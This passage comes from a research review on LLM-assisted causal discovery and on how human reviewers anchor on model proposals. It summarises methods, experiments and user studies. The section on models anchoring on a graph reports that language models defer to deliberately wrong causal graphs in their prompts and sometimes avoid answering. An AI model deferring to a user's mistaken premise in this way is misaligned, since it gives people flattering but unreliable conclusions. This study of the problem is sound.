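*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (August 2026) combines answers with data by averaging. For each pair, each source spreads a total of 1 over four possibilities: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, an undirected link or no link. With invented figures, the calculation for smoking and lung damage might look like this:

| Source | S → D | D → S | Undirected | No link |
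|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Language models | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The program keeps a link if support for its existence in any form is at least 0.3. It points each link in the better-supported direction and adds links from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would create a loop. Here it draws S → D.

The researchers tested this on their 26 disguised networks, which have between 8 and 70 variables. For the statistical source, they combined PC and two score-based algorithms on samples of 10,000 rows. For the other source, they combined 18 responses from three small commercial language models. The average F1 was 0.66 for the algorithms, 0.57 for the models and 0.76 for the combination. In 22 of the 26 networks, the combination scored higher than either source alone.

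The algorithms found 80% of the true links, compared with 60% for the language models. But when the models found a link, they got its direction right 96% of the time, compared with 77% for the algorithms. Part of this gap arises because the data don't determine some directions and the program breaks ties alphabetically. Among 312 true links where the algorithms favoured the wrong direction or did not clearly favour either, combining the two sources gave the right direction for 210.

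Only 7% of the models' false links were true links reversed. Another 31% were indirect effects, and 30% joined variables with a common cause. Data can often expose the last two kinds of mistake, so it makes sense to trust models more on a link's direction than on whether it exists.

SHD improved less than F1, falling from 24.7 for the algorithms to 22.3 for the combination. The combination had a lower SHD than the better source in only 16 networks. The simulated data were clean and had no hidden causes, so the researchers think the results overstate how well the algorithms would do in practice.

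With equal weights, a reviewer who is certain that a link is false cannot remove it if every algorithm finds it, because the average support is 0.5. The reviewer's answer would need a weight of more than 0.7 to prune the link. Conversely, a source that gives a link a probability of 0.6 can add it even if every algorithm rejects it. A false S → R could enter the graph this way.

The program also doesn't propagate edge directions or check for new colliders, so it could combine S → D from one source with R → D from another. Multiplying probabilities, as *Causal Preference Elicitation* does for whole graphs, avoids both problems. A near-certain "no" from either source outweighs a mild "yes", and a graph that the data rule out stays ruled out.

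Hiremath and colleagues object to a related technique, in which the program takes a statistical score such as the BIC and adds a bonus for links the expert prefers. The data's contribution to the score grows with the sample size, but the bonus doesn't, so one of them usually dominates.

In the smoking example, the link between S and D improves the log-likelihood by about 1.3 with 20 people and about 63 with 1,000. An expert who thinks the link is 20 times less likely to be present than absent would subtract 3 from the score. This fixed adjustment would decide whether to include the link in the small sample but not in the large one, which seems reasonable because more data should count for more. An equal average doesn't give more data more weight, because the expert's share stays at one half however many rows there are.

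Their objection to changing the tests is stronger. If a program subtracts a bonus from a test statistic, the usual thresholds no longer apply, and nobody knows how often the test will be wrong.

### Claims that tests can block

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, presented at the UAI conference in 2026, treats the results of independence tests as claims it may have to reject. Its method builds on assumption-based argumentation, a form of logic in which conflicting statements "attack" one another. The program looks for a set of statements that some causal graph can satisfy. If there is none, it drops the least credible test result and tries again.

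The researchers illustrate this with an example in which education and race are separate causes of occupation. In a sample, the tests correctly find education and race independent. The tests also find them independent given occupation, which is wrong because occupation is a collider. The two results can't both hold alongside the other tests. The program drops the weaker one and recovers the true graph, while a version of PC that accepts both recovers only some of the edge directions.

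A language model then supplies arrows that the graph must have and arrows that it must not have. The program asks the model five times and keeps only the claims that appear every time. It uses a required arrow only if that link survived the initial tests. The model can therefore set the direction of a link but can't add one, so the false S → R would never enter the graph.

Once the program accepts a direction, the data can rarely overturn it, because the program treats the direction as a fact and resolves any conflict by dropping more test results. If the model claimed both S → D and R → D, for example, the program would have to discard correct evidence that smoking and disease are associated overall but independent given lung damage. The researchers leave the option of dropping weak claims instead to future work.

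The test used 54 random graphs. Matching each graph's shape to part of CauseNet, a large collection of causal statements from the web, gave the variables meaning without reusing a famous network. The table shows the average SHD when Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the claims.

| Variables | PC variant | PC variant with claims as hard constraints | Argumentation, data only | Argumentation with claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
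| 5 | 3.29 | 1.50 | 2.03 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 7.06 | 6.21 | 6.17 | 5.63 |
| 15 | 8.81 | 7.87 | 7.90 | 7.55 |

Argumentation with claims had the lowest SHD at every size, but its lead over simple hard constraints was small. With 15 variables, the hard constraints had a slightly higher F1, 0.67 against 0.65. One reason is that the tests sometimes delete a true link, and the program then blocks a correct claim about its direction. In one family of 15-variable graphs, this happened to 14% of the correct required arrows. Filtering the claims may matter more than how the program enforces them, although the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

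The quality of the claims mattered a lot. When the claims were poor and the test results were good, adding the claims lowered F1 by 0.122 on average. Detailed descriptions of the variables often improved the claims but sometimes misled the model. When the model was given only the variables' names, the worst average loss in F1 was 0.013.

The test conditions also favoured the model. Another model had seen the true graph when it wrote the descriptions, and the "truth" came from the kind of web text that models train on. That text would not include a reviewer's knowledge of a particular clinic or population.

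### Answers that only set the order of tests

Guess2Graph, which Hiremath and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, gives the expert the least authority. The expert guesses the graph, and the program uses the guess to decide which links to test first, but only the tests can remove a link.

The order of the tests matters because PC chooses later tests based on which links remain. Suppose that a false link between smoking and a person's home region remains after the first round. PC will then also test whether smoking and lung damage are independent given region, and with a small sample, each extra test can make a true link look false. If PC removes the link between smoking and region first, it may never run the extra test. Guess2Graph therefore starts with the links that the expert thinks are false.

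Hiremath and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method finds the right links no matter how inaccurate the expert is. With a finite sample, the chance of getting every link right rises with the expert's accuracy. If the expert is right about at least half of the pairs, that chance is on average at least as high as with a random order.

The method has two versions. PC-Guess, like PC, tries small sets of other variables first. Its finite-sample guarantee covers only one round at a time, because a gain in one round can cause problems in the next. gPC-Guess tests each link against sets of every size before moving on, so it can use a good guess immediately. Its guarantee covers the whole search, but a bad guess can make it rely on large sets, for which tests are less reliable.

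In simulations with 20 variables and only 100 rows, gPC-Guess was the most accurate method when the expert was right at least about 70% of the time. PC-Guess gained at most about 5%. On 100 rows of the protein data, guesses from Claude Opus 4.1 improved gPC-Guess by 15%, putting it about 10 points above the other methods. The protein network is public, so Claude may have been trained on it. The gains shrink as the sample grows, because the tests are then more reliable without the guesses. When the expert was right less than half the time, F1 fell by about 8%.

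The guarantee is limited. It compares gPC-Guess with the same algorithm in random order, not with the best alternative. It covers only the chance of getting every link right, which is tiny in a large graph, and it assumes there are no hidden common causes.

It also assumes that the expert is equally accurate about true and false links. In a graph with 20 variables and 30 links, an expert who answers "no link" for every pair is correct for about 84% of them but gives the program no order to follow.

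The main limitation is that the method uses the expert only to find links, not to determine their direction. It can't learn from a reviewer that smoking comes before lung damage, which is the kind of information the data most often lack. This suggests using reviewers' guesses about whether links exist to order the tests, and accepting their judgment on direction only where the data leave it open. A link that a reviewer attributes to an unrecorded cause, such as the childhood infection, needs separate treatment because tests on the recorded variables will keep supporting it.

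## Anchoring on the model's suggestions

A reviewer has usually seen the model's proposal before answering, and the proposal can change the answer. Methods that combine a reviewer's answers with data still treat those answers as the reviewer's own knowledge, perhaps with some errors. Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. The two overlap, but a reviewer can think hard about a proposed link and still anchor on it, whereas one who accepts it without reading it has not judged it.

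### Three ways a review can fail

A reviewer may accept a false link because the model proposed it. In the smoking example, someone drawing the graph alone might leave out S → R, but keep it if the model proposes it with a fluent explanation about smoke and inflamed airways. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that models can write convincing policy proposals from weak causal evidence, and that people who adopt those proposals without checking may intervene on the wrong cause.

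A reviewer may also fail to add a link that the model left out, because nothing on the screen prompts them to consider it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of older automated systems in fields such as aviation make both kinds of error, overlooking problems that the system doesn't flag and acting on its wrong advice.

Finally, a reviewer may take agreement with the model as confirmation when both learned the claim from the same literature. If textbooks wrongly describe one disease as a cause of another, a model trained on them and a doctor who studied them will probably both accept the false link. The doctor can make this mistake without ever seeing the model's proposal, so showing the proposal only after the doctor has given a judgment won't prevent it.

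### What unread proposals cost

An invented example illustrates the size of the first two problems. Suppose the true graph has 40 links, and the model proposes 28 of them plus 12 false ones. A careful reviewer keeps 90% of the true proposals and rejects 75% of the false ones. A hurried reviewer accepts half of the proposals without reading them and judges the rest as carefully as the first reviewer.

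| Review | True links kept | False links kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 12 | 70% | 70% |
| Every proposal read | 25.2 | 3 | 89% | 63% |
| Half accepted unread | 26.6 | 7.5 | 78% | 66.5% |

The hurried reviewer leaves two and a half times as many false links in the graph. F1 falls only from 0.74 to 0.72, because the hurried reviewer also wrongly removes fewer true links, which makes up for much of the lost precision. A study that reported only F1 could easily miss the increase in false links.

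Pruning the proposals cannot raise recall above 70%. A reviewer who judged all 40 correctly would reach 100% precision but still miss 12 links.

### Evidence from neighbouring tasks

No published experiment appears to measure how strongly people anchor when they review causal links. The evidence is indirect and comes from tasks such as labelling text, diagnosing patients and pricing houses.

The closest parallel is probably *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), in which four policy experts analysed interviews about AI policy in India. They first listed the topics the interviews covered, which resembles drawing a graph, and then assigned topics to paragraphs, which resembles judging links one by one.

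Two of the experts started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics. They mostly grouped or deleted its suggestions instead of adding their own, and ended up with 12 topics between them. The two experts who worked without the list produced 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed. One of the five, civil society advocacy, applied to about 16% of the text in that stage.

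In the second stage, each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels shown. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4 by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.44 when the experts worked alone and 0.72 when they saw the labels. With the labels, the experts also worked at 225 words per minute instead of 96. Adults read at roughly 225 words per minute, so the experts can't have spent much time considering alternatives.

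The study had only four experts and no independent answer key, so some of the extra agreement may reflect good suggestions. But if GPT-4's labels had simply been right, the experts should have chosen more of them when working alone.

Medical experiments can show whether suggestions cause errors, because the researchers know the right answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations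 for three of the six cases.

Physicians with sound advice gave the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. If the whole drop fell on the three flawed cases, accuracy on those would be about 62%, so most physicians resisted the planted errors but many did not. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

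Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did include a baseline. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The usual measure of anchoring here is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate, and more under time pressure.

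It is sensible to give weight to good advice, and the experts were more accurate with the AI than without it. The clearer sign of harm is that experts abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong advice about 7% of the time. Earlier medical studies reported rates between 6% and 11%. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between two sessions held two weeks apart.

People also miss some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of the errors in which digits were wrong, but only 31% of those that required understanding the definitions. A false S → R is an error of the second type, because recognizing it requires understanding what "direct" means. A reviewer in a hurry is likely to catch an arrow from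 blood sugar to age and miss one like S → R.

### How far expertise protects

Experts often believe they can use a suggestion without being swayed by it. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers varied the listing prices they gave to estate agents and students. The agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, anchored on those prices as heavily as the students. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it. A reviewer's statement that they judged each link independently is therefore weak evidence that they did.

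Other results are more favourable to experts. In the pathology experiment, participants with more professional experience relied less on the AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks that meant little to them, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine that found bias did too, but their evidence for it was much weaker.

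Reviewing causal links falls somewhere between these cases. Reviewers know the subject, but few doctors or economists routinely decide whether an effect is direct. Their experience may keep them from believing that a disease causes smoking, but it may do little to stop them from accepting S → R.

Experience with a subject can also interfere with using a causal diagram. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which people answered everyday questions about health and money, some of them with causal information. On questions about managing diabetes, this information helped people with no personal experience of the disease but led people with that experience to do worse. It also lowered the confidence of experienced people and raised that of the others. The participants were using causal information, not checking it, so the result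 is only weak evidence of how well experts would spot a false arrow. But it suggests that experts don't simply add a graph to what they already know.

### Agreement that confirms nothing

Suppose a proposed link is as likely to be true as false before anyone judges it, and the model and the reviewer are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and both accept the link, the probability that it is true is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If the reviewer's belief comes from the same source as the model's, the second opinion adds no information and the probability stays at 80%, although the record of the review looks the same in both cases.

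Showing the proposals to reviewers creates more of this empty agreement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to label quotations from community discussions. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The groups chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when they couldn't see the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could. The number of quotations labelled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

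The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the workers' labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although the suggestions were the same in both comparisons. If experts draw a reference graph after reading a model's proposals, that model will score too well against it in the same way. The workers who saw suggestions also reported more confidence but did no better on questions that tested their understanding. High ratings for a model's graph, or greater confidence among users of a program such as CausalChat, may therefore be a sign of anchoring.

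Adding a second reviewer won't solve this if both reviewers see the same proposals. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between annotators overstates quality when the same suggestions influenced all of them. A second model may not help much either. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama resembled each other more than they resembled people. Llama had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, but only 0.44 against the labels of people working alone.

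One way to get a more independent check is to record why the reviewer believes in a link. A reviewer who cites the guidelines adds little, because the model has probably learned from them. An observation from the reviewer's own clinic, such as that patients with childhood infections also had this disease, is information the model could not have had. Experiments and data that nobody used to build the graph are also independent of the literature.

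### When the model anchors on a graph

A model can also anchor on a reviewer's mistake. If a reviewer's mistaken arrow becomes part of the next prompt, the model may produce arguments for it. In *因果推論におけるLLMの構造的迎合の定量化とプロンプトによる抑制*, a Japanese paper on models' deference to causal graphs, Igarashi and Ichikawa (2026) gave four language models deliberately incorrect graphs.

The five test cases involved a collider. For example, two unrelated strengths may each help an applicant win a university place, which makes them look related among admitted students. The wrong graphs had an arrow between the two variables, in one direction or the other, or showed admission as their common cause. The prompt included summary statistics and a statement that the data covered only the selected group.

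The researchers subtracted the share of a model's causal claims that matched the true graph from the share that matched the wrong one. A score of 1 means that every claim followed the wrong graph, and a negative score means that the claims fitted the true graph better. They compared three instructions:

- Follow the graph even if the statistics conflict with it.
- Treat the graph as a hypothesis, check it against the statistics, and give conclusions for both the original and a corrected graph.
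- Do the same check, but give conclusions only for the corrected graph.

All four models deferred less to the graph when the instruction changed from following it to checking it. This is a weak test of anchoring, because the models in the first condition were only following the prompt. The third instruction is more informative. Under it, the outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini still stayed away from the wrong graph, but those of Gemini 2.0 Flash moved back towards it, which Igarashi and Ichikawa suggest may be an anchoring effect.

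Most of the models also made fewer causal claims when they had to verify the graph, and Llama 3.3 made fewer still under the third instruction, so part of the improvement came from models avoiding an answer. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer should not treat a model's argument for an arrow as support if the arrow was already in the prompt. Asking about that pair of variables in a fresh prompt without the graph would be safer.

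### Judging before seeing the proposal

The best-tested remedy is to ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the model's. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) shows why the order matters. In one of its experiments, people estimated a quantity after reading background information and an anchor, a number that could pull their estimate. The anchor had a weaker pull when people read the information first. Their average estimate was then 68% as far from the anchor as the true value was, compared with 51% when they saw the anchor first.

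Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present, just as most possible links in a large causal graph are absent. Some radiologists saw the AI's results from the start, and others recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their minds afterwards and took no longer overall. Anchoring was minimal for findings that could threaten the animal's life, so it may help to tell reviewers which links would change the study's conclusion.

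However, people who answer before seeing a model's suggestion sometimes give up a correct answer when the suggestion is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 members of the public judge how likely defendants were to be guilty. In one case, the AI's verdict contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards. Once the first group had seen the verdict and could revise their answers, only 43.2% were right. The corresponding figure for people who saw the verdict first was 34.2%, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

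Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong verdict outright, while 67 chose "medium" probability, perhaps partly because some of the testimony was ambiguous. The same shift could leave a false link in a causal graph if a reviewer moves from "no link" to "not sure" and follows the sensible rule of keeping doubtful links. A program should therefore keep the reviewer's first answer and treat any later change as a reason to look again.

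People who answer before seeing the AI's verdict also lose some good advice. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who saw its verdict first got both right, against 35.1% of those who judged alone. The AI in the X-ray study was more accurate than the radiologists, so anchoring on it slightly improved their results. Whether it is worth having people answer first depends on how often the model is wrong, and models are often wrong about whether a causal link exists.

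People may also dislike the extra effort. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that interfaces that force people to think, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's advice, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought.

Another reason to ask people for their judgment before showing them the model's proposal is that advice discourages them from admitting doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. An "undecided" button may therefore help little if the proposal is already on the screen, and a forced guess about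 one link's direction can affect conclusions about other links.

The choice of questions can reveal what the model proposed. If a program asks only about pairs for which the model proposed a link, a reviewer will soon learn that the expected answer is "yes". Including pairs for which it proposed none would prevent this.

### Changing how the proposal looks

Hiding that a suggestion came from a model doesn't seem to help. Schroeder and colleagues labelled the suggestions "Suggested tags" for some workers and "Suggested tags from AI" for others, and both groups adopted them at similarly high rates. Hiding the source could even do harm. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and reviewers can't apply that scepticism without knowing where a suggestion came from.

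The only evidence for showing both directions of a link comes from tests on models. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's average answer to one question was 10.0 without a hint. Hints that pointed different ways moved it to 13.5 or 8.7, even when the model reasoned step by step. With both hints in the prompt, the average was 10.1. Telling the model to ignore the hint didn't work reliably. Long and colleagues showed their language models both directions in one question, with "lung cancer causes cigarette smoking" as option A and "cigarette smoking causes lung cancer" as option B.

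A form for reviewers should offer "no direct link" and "hidden common cause" alongside the two causal directions, and vary the order of the options from question to question. This takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even without evidence from human reviewers.

The effort needed to reject a proposal probably matters more. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the others, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same. A form that requires a reason for removing a link but not for keeping it would push reviewers towards acceptance in the same way. It should require a reason for both or for neither.

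### Warnings and planted errors

Evidence on warnings is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task, though the participants weren't medical experts. But Requarth describes a study in which biased writing suggestions shifted people's opinions on social issues whether or not they had been warned. Warnings may work better when there is a right answer to check against.

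Information about each case may be more useful than a general warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians. As in the earlier trial, three of the six ChatGPT recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

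A similar signal could appear next to each proposed link, but it would probably work less well there. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. Models that all learned the same mistake from the literature would mark a false link as correct.

Planted false links could show whether a reviewer is paying attention, but there is little reason to think they would make the reviewer more attentive. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half the participants first saw three wrong suggestions, and they checked the next seven no better than people who first saw three correct ones. Telling reviewers about planted errors, or giving feedback after each miss, might work better, but the experiment didn't test either.

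Planting false links is more promising as a way to measure how carefully reviewers check. In the invented example, the careful reviewer accepts 25% of false links, and the hurried one accepts 62.5%. With eight planted links, the careful reviewer would accept five or more only about 3% of the time, and the hurried one about 65% of the time. The planted links would have to be as plausible as S → R, because almost any reviewer would reject absurd ones. The program would also have to remove the planted links before they affected the direction of other links.

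### Asking for what is missing

None of these remedies adds a link that the model failed to propose. *FlowExtract* (2026), a paper on converting maintenance flowcharts into digital form, argues that such omissions shouldn't be the main worry, because checkers notice missing information more easily than wrong information. It recommends that a program extract only what is fairly certain and let people fill the gaps.

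That makes sense when the original flowchart is there to compare against. A person reviewing a causal graph has no original, so they can't tell an arrow that is missing by mistake from one that was correctly left out. The policy experts who began with GPT-4's list rarely added topics, although five were missing. A short list of proposals would reduce the false links a reviewer might accept, but would also lower the maximum recall.

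No experiment appears to test whether asking reviewers for missing links works. Suppose the invented graph has 20 variables and 150 pairs with no proposed link, and 12 of those pairs should have one. Asking about one of the 150 pairs at random would find a missing link only 8% of the time. Asking "What else directly affects this variable?" once per variable takes 20 questions and lets the reviewer search their own memory. If the careful reviewer found half of the missing links this way and added no false ones, recall would rise from 63% to 78%, which is higher than pruning alone can achieve.

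The timing of that question probably matters as much as its wording. The experts who came up with topics missing from GPT-4's list had worked without it, so reviewers should name causes before they see any proposals. They should include causes that aren't in the data, such as the childhood infection.

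## What studies with users and experts found

The direct evidence on how people handle a language model's causal proposals comes from six students, three interviewed experts, 32 people who answered a questionnaire and a few project teams. No larger controlled trial appears to have followed. These studies measured what people accept, how fast they work and how confident they feel. They give much less evidence on whether the finished graphs are correct, because few of them had reliable answers to check the graphs against.

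### Six students and nine links

Zhang and colleagues tested CausalChat, their program that shows GPT-4's ratings of a link as a bar chart, with six university students who knew no epidemiology. The students took a tutorial and had to answer every question in a quiz correctly. They then worked on a graph of five variables about US counties: food environment, poor health, primary care doctors, debt relative to income, and life expectancy. Nine of the ten pairs of variables had an undirected link. Students could set the direction of each link, remove it, or add a confounder or a mediator.

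Every student resolved three links in each of three stages. In the first stage, a bar showed how each change affected the BIC, a score that weighs a graph's fit against its complexity. In the second, students could also send ready-made prompts to GPT-4 and read its text answers. The third stage added charts and a panel with GPT-4's explanations.

| Result | Fit score | GPT-4 text | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
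| Links resolved wrongly | 5 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Valid confounders added | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Valid mediators added | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean time per link | not reported | 3.3 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Mean confidence | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The charts seem to have worked much better than the text, but all six students used the tools in the same order. By the third stage, they had practised on six links and read GPT-4's explanations of how some of the same five variables affect one another. Either the practice or the explanations could have helped them with the last three links.

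Zhang and colleagues argue that the order of the tools worked against the charts. Students chose which links to resolve at each stage, so they probably took the easy ones first and left the hardest for last. This is plausible, and it may also explain why the text stage had more errors than the first stage. But the study cannot separate the difficulty of the links from the effect of practice. Three tools can be ordered in six ways, so each of the six students could have used them in a different order.

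The sample is also very small, with 18 decisions in each stage. If those decisions were independent, a gap as large as the one between text and charts would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and a gap as large as the one between the fit score and the charts about 18% of the time. But the decisions were not independent, because each student made three per stage. If two students got every link wrong in the second stage, they would account for six of its seven errors.

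The fit score was a weak baseline for deciding which way links should point. As in the smoking example, reversing some links leaves the BIC unchanged, so the bar would not have moved. For those links, the students had only their own knowledge to go on, and none of them were experts.

The main text of the paper doesn't explain who decided which answers were right. An experiment on the life expectancy of whole counties is hardly possible, so the answer key must rest on somebody's judgement or on published research. If the judges relied on the same literature as GPT-4, a student who always followed the longest bar would have scored well without thinking about the link. The study has no result for GPT-4 alone, so it can't show whether the students added anything to GPT-4's ratings.

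Checking the 190 pairs in a graph of 20 variables would take more than ten hours at 3.3 minutes per pair, but less than three at 0.9 minutes. One student found the text hard because it meant remembering the answers to many prompts at once. A chart removes that burden but makes it easier to accept a verdict without checking it. According to the researchers, the students read some of the explanations behind the ratings, so they weren't simply copying the chart.

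Students' confidence rose from 2.5 to 3.3 between the first two stages, while the number of wrong links rose from five to seven. Harder links could explain the extra errors but not the higher confidence. The students rated their confidence in each tool as a whole, so their ratings can't show whether they were most confident about the links they got right. Schroeder and colleagues also found that GPT-4's suggestions raised confidence without improving understanding.

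The most useful result may be how many variables the six students added. With only the fit score, they added one mediator and no confounders, explaining that they had concentrated on relationships they felt sure about and lacked the expertise to think of others. They added ten variables with GPT-4's text and twelve with the charts. This is some evidence that a model can help people find missing causes, which pruning can't do. But the researchers counted none of these 22 additions as wrong, which suggests that their standard for a valid addition was lenient.

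### Three experts and a graph with a planted mistake

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed three experts from their own university, who worked in health policy, exposure science and environmental epidemiology. Each received a graph about opioid deaths in which two links had no direction and one pointed the wrong way. All three repaired the graph with CausalChat and then suggested further factors. There was no comparison group, and these experts knew a lot about causal inference, so they might have done just as well without the program.

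The health policy expert expected treatment for withdrawal to lie between opioid prescriptions and deaths. She took it as validation when CausalChat listed it as a mediator, but this is weak validation because GPT-4 probably learned about withdrawal treatment from the same literature. She also thought the program could remind experts of factors they had overlooked, which is a better reason to use it. The environmental epidemiologist would use it earlier, to plan which data to collect and which papers to read.

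The exposure scientist began the session sceptical of automated causal discovery because he thought observational data can reveal only correlations. He preferred to build the graph from existing knowledge and then use data to estimate the strength of each link. This avoids the absurd arrows that algorithms draw, but it also means not using data to find missing or unnecessary links, which is the main thing data can do for a graph.

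Two of the three experts worried about GPT-4's sources, because it sometimes has no reference for a claim and may not distinguish rigorous research from weak. They thought trained scientists could filter out poor studies but other users might treat the program as the final authority. The health policy expert suggested a notice that some links may be missing or point the wrong way.

### Rating graphs by how they look

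Constantinou and colleagues studied how accurate people think causal graphs are. They invited about 1,500 people to fill in a questionnaire, and 32 replied. The questionnaire covered five case studies: football matches, COVID-19 in the UK, property investment, childhood diarrhoea in India, and reoffending by mentally ill prisoners (ForMed). For each, participants saw a graph by domain experts, a graph that combined GPT-4's answers to ten prompts, and a graph that combined the output of discovery algorithms. They rated each graph from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate" and judged how likely it was that people, an algorithm or a language model had made it.

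Participants rated GPT-4's graph the most accurate in all five cases. They rated the experts' graph slightly lower and the algorithms' graph much lower. They often mistook GPT-4's graphs for the experts' and the experts' for GPT-4's.

These results don't show that GPT-4 knows more than the experts. The researchers estimated that a case study would take six minutes on average, or about two minutes per graph. The experts' graph for ForMed has 95 links, so a participant working at that pace would have a little over one second for each. Many didn't try, and participants answered only 45% of the questions about ForMed, compared with 93% of those about football.

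Participants also had no answer key, so they could judge only whether a graph matched what they already believed. A direct arrow from smoking to respiratory disease looks right to almost everyone, even if in the data smoking affects the disease only through lung damage. Missing arrows are hard to notice, so this kind of rating favors graphs that contain only a few obvious links.

GPT-4's graphs may have had few links. Constantinou and colleagues say they included a link in the combined graph only if it appeared in at least two-thirds of GPT-4's ten answers. Under that rule, GPT-4's diarrhoea graph would have 9 links, compared with 68 in the experts' graph. No link met the rule for ForMed, so either the researchers relaxed it there or participants rated a graph with no links.

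The algorithms had the opposite disadvantage. Constantinou and colleagues point out that algorithms can produce arrows as irrational as one from rainbow to rain, and a single arrow like that can discredit a whole graph. Suppose an algorithm finds the undirected graph S — D — R in the smoking data and must choose among the three tied graphs at random. Two of the three contain an arrow from lung damage to smoking. Participants would rate those two badly, even though each connects the right pairs of variables.

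The questionnaire measures plausibility. Its results suggest that people can easily spot causal arrows that an algorithm has pointed the wrong way. But if reviewers can't tell a model's graph from an expert's, looking for implausible links won't help them find the model's mistakes.

### Clinicians prune a draft

In *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus*, Zahoor, Constantinou and colleagues (2025) had clinicians review, one by one, the causal links GPT-4 proposed for diabetes that develops during pregnancy. The study used data from 1,808 patients at a maternity hospital in Cork, Ireland, but GPT-4 received only the names of the variables when it drafted the graph. The researchers then searched recent studies for evidence on each link and dropped the links with little support, assuming they were probably indirect effects.

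Two clinical specialists each received the draft, a list of the proposed links and a summary of the literature. They reviewed the links separately and then met to settle their differences. They removed links they considered speculative, redundant or clinically unjustified. For example, they rejected the links to diabetes from weight change and from having had a baby over 4.5 kg because of doubts about direction and confounding.

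These two mistakes show that a variable's name can leave out information needed to judge a causal link. In the hospital's data, "diabetes" means diabetes that existed before the pregnancy, and "change in weight" means weight gained during it. An arrow from weight change to diabetes therefore runs backwards in time, but GPT-4 had no way of knowing that. Similarly, having had a large baby before is more often a sign of a mother's high blood sugar than a cause of it.

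Zahoor and colleagues don't report how many links GPT-4 proposed or how many the clinicians removed, and they describe no links that the clinicians added. The clinicians worked separately, which protected them from each other's opinions, but they saw GPT-4's draft and the literature before forming a view, so anchoring may have limited what they changed.

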